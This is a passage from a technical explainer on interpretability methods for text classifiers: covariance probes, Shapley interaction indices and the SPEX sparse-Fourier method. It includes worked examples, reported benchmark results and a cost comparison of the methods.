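In one comparison, linear and covariance probes predicted whether a model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out to be correct. For the frozen GLM-4.7-Flash, a mean-pooled linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.768 on 2,960 held-out answers, and the best covariance probe reached 0.790. The gain of 0.022 is small, and the two probes used different layers and training schedules. When vectors of 4,096 coordinates are reduced to 64, a covariance head has roughly half a million weights, compared with a few thousand for a linear head.

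Sarfati and colleagues also probed an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for forecasting. Across layers and points in the reasoning, covariance probes were best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and they were much better calibrated than attention probes. When a calibrated probe outputs 70%, the answer is correct about 70% of the time. The chosen covariance probe had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, although both ranked the answers about equally well.

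### Interaction indices

Neither quadratic nor covariance heads reveal the interactions inside the language model. To find those, a developer has to mask words in the text and rerun the whole model. Each mask should take up as many tokens as the word it replaces, to keep $T$ fixed.

The interaction of two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages it over subsets $S$ of the other words. With $n$ words in the text and $f(S)$ for the score when only the words in $S$ are visible, it is

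$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)\Big].$$

The weights give each possible number of other visible words the same total weight. Suppose "not" and "good" interact by −4.5 when a third word, "film", is masked and by −3.5 when it is visible. With only these three words in the text, each case has a weight of ½, so the index is −4. Banzhaf indices instead give every subset of the other words the same weight.

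Adding this index to ordinary Shapley values would count part of the interaction twice. For "not good" alone, the Shapley values already add up to the score of −2, and the index would add another −4.5. Newer indices define the single-word and pair terms together. For this two-word text, the Shapley-Taylor index gives −0.5 to "not", 3 to "good" and −4.5 to the pair, which add up to −2.

Indices that cover groups of up to $d$ words are hard to scale because a text of $n$ words has on the order of $n^d$ such groups. A 200-word text has about 1.3 million groups of exactly three words. Before 2025, benchmarks for these indices used inputs with no more than about 20 parts.

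### How SPEX searches for the important groups

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They write the score as a sum over all groups of words $K$:

$$f(m)=\sum_{K}(-1)^{|K\cap m|}\,F(K),$$

where $m$ is the set of visible words. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. In the "not good" example, the coefficients are 0.125 for the empty group, 1.375 for "not", −0.375 for "good" and −1.125 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of −4.5.

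SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It scores the text under carefully chosen masking patterns, which sort the coefficients into 256 bins and add up those that fall into the same bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the measurement with shifted patterns. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in its group. The sequence of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, makes this work despite small disturbances.
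3. It uses three different ways of sorting the coefficients, so that two that share a bin in one are likely to be separate in another. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it updates the other bins and tries again.

The number of model runs is roughly

$$3\times 2^8\times 5\log_2 n.$$

SPEX needs about 29,000 model runs for a text of 200 words and 38,000 for one of 1,000. Masking each word and each pair of words once takes fewer runs for texts of up to roughly 250 words, but it measures each interaction only with all the other words present. SPEX also looks for interactions among larger groups, of up to about five words.

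### What SPEX has shown so far

Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered coefficients predicted the model's output under 10,000 new random masks per text. On inputs too long for the older indices, SPEX predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single number, such as SHAP and LIME. On shorter inputs, it was competitive with the best older indices, but their running time grew rapidly with length and SPEX's did not.

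The sentiment classifier in these tests was a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The other tasks used an off-the-shelf Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the measured output was how likely it was to give its original answer when parts of the prompt were masked. Neither setup had a mean-pooled head on a frozen model, but SPEX would work on one because it needs only a model's outputs.

A good result under random masks may not carry over to small edits. The masking patterns hide about half of the words on average, and the test masks are random too, but most users want to know what happens when one or two words are removed from a complete text. A half-masked message may also be unlike anything a frozen left-to-right model has processed. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, inserting mask tokens made nearly every text unnatural for the off-the-shelf Gemma. Before relying on SPEX, a developer should compare its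 predictions with the effects of a few dozen actual deletions.

Scoring groups of words can reveal interactions that a heatmap with one number per word misses. In "Her acting never fails to impress", per-word methods treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words, while SPEX reports them as a pair. In a changed version of the trolley problem, where the trolley is heading away from the people, GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

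Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human annotations in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the three-sentence group that SPEX ranked most important matched the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. Across the dataset, SPEX recovered marked sentences at a higher rate than the older indices. But the measure is only the share of each group's sentences that people had marked, so a "group" of one marked sentence gets full credit. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also objects that the annotations are a flat list and do not record how the pieces of evidence combine. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences than that it finds the right interactions.

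The number of runs is the main obstacle in practice. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a successor designed to need fewer, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* puts the reduction at a factor of ten for similar faithfulness. A 200-word text would then need about 2,900 runs, which is practical for investigating a disputed decision but not for explaining every message that a monitor flags.

### Which remedy to use

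The accuracy results come from different tasks, so they do not rank the methods. The costs are easier to compare. This table assumes a text of 200 words with one token per word:

| Method | Effect on accuracy | Model runs per explanation | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-Linear, unmodified BERT | 9 to 27 points below fine-tuned BERT | None, if the dictionary covers the text | 399 fixed coefficients for words and two-word phrases |
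| Quadratic head | Bilinear probe: −0.7 to +1.5 F1 points against linear | 1 | 200 single terms and 19,900 pair terms |
| Covariance head | +0.022 AUROC over linear in one comparison | 1 | 200 token scores |
| SPEX | None, since the classifier stays the same | About 29,000 | A short list of groups, if few groups matter |

Of these methods, Aug-Linear is the only one whose explanation a person can check in advance. An auditor can read the dictionary, find a coefficient that makes no sense and change it, knowing exactly how the change will affect every text. This justifies some loss of accuracy when the decisive evidence is usually a short phrase, as in sentiment analysis. Aug-Linear is poorly suited to detecting deception or requests whose harm depends on an earlier message.

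Aug-Linear can also be used for only the easy cases. When Singh and colleagues used it for the half of the texts it was most confident about and a fine-tuned BERT for the rest, average accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

Product terms bring only small gains over a linear head, and a full table of pairs is too long to read. A display could show the ten largest pair terms and sum the rest in a single entry. If that entry is large, the reader should know that the visible pairs do not explain the score. A covariance head avoids this problem only because it ignores interactions between positions.

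Masking is the best choice for questions about words rather than hidden states. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and that reviewing its results by hand can be slow. Masking larger units, such as sentences, reduces the computation and makes the results easier to review. For a text of 20 sentences, scoring the full text and then masking each sentence and each pair takes 211 runs. The developer can then repeat the test on the individual words of the two sentences that interact most.
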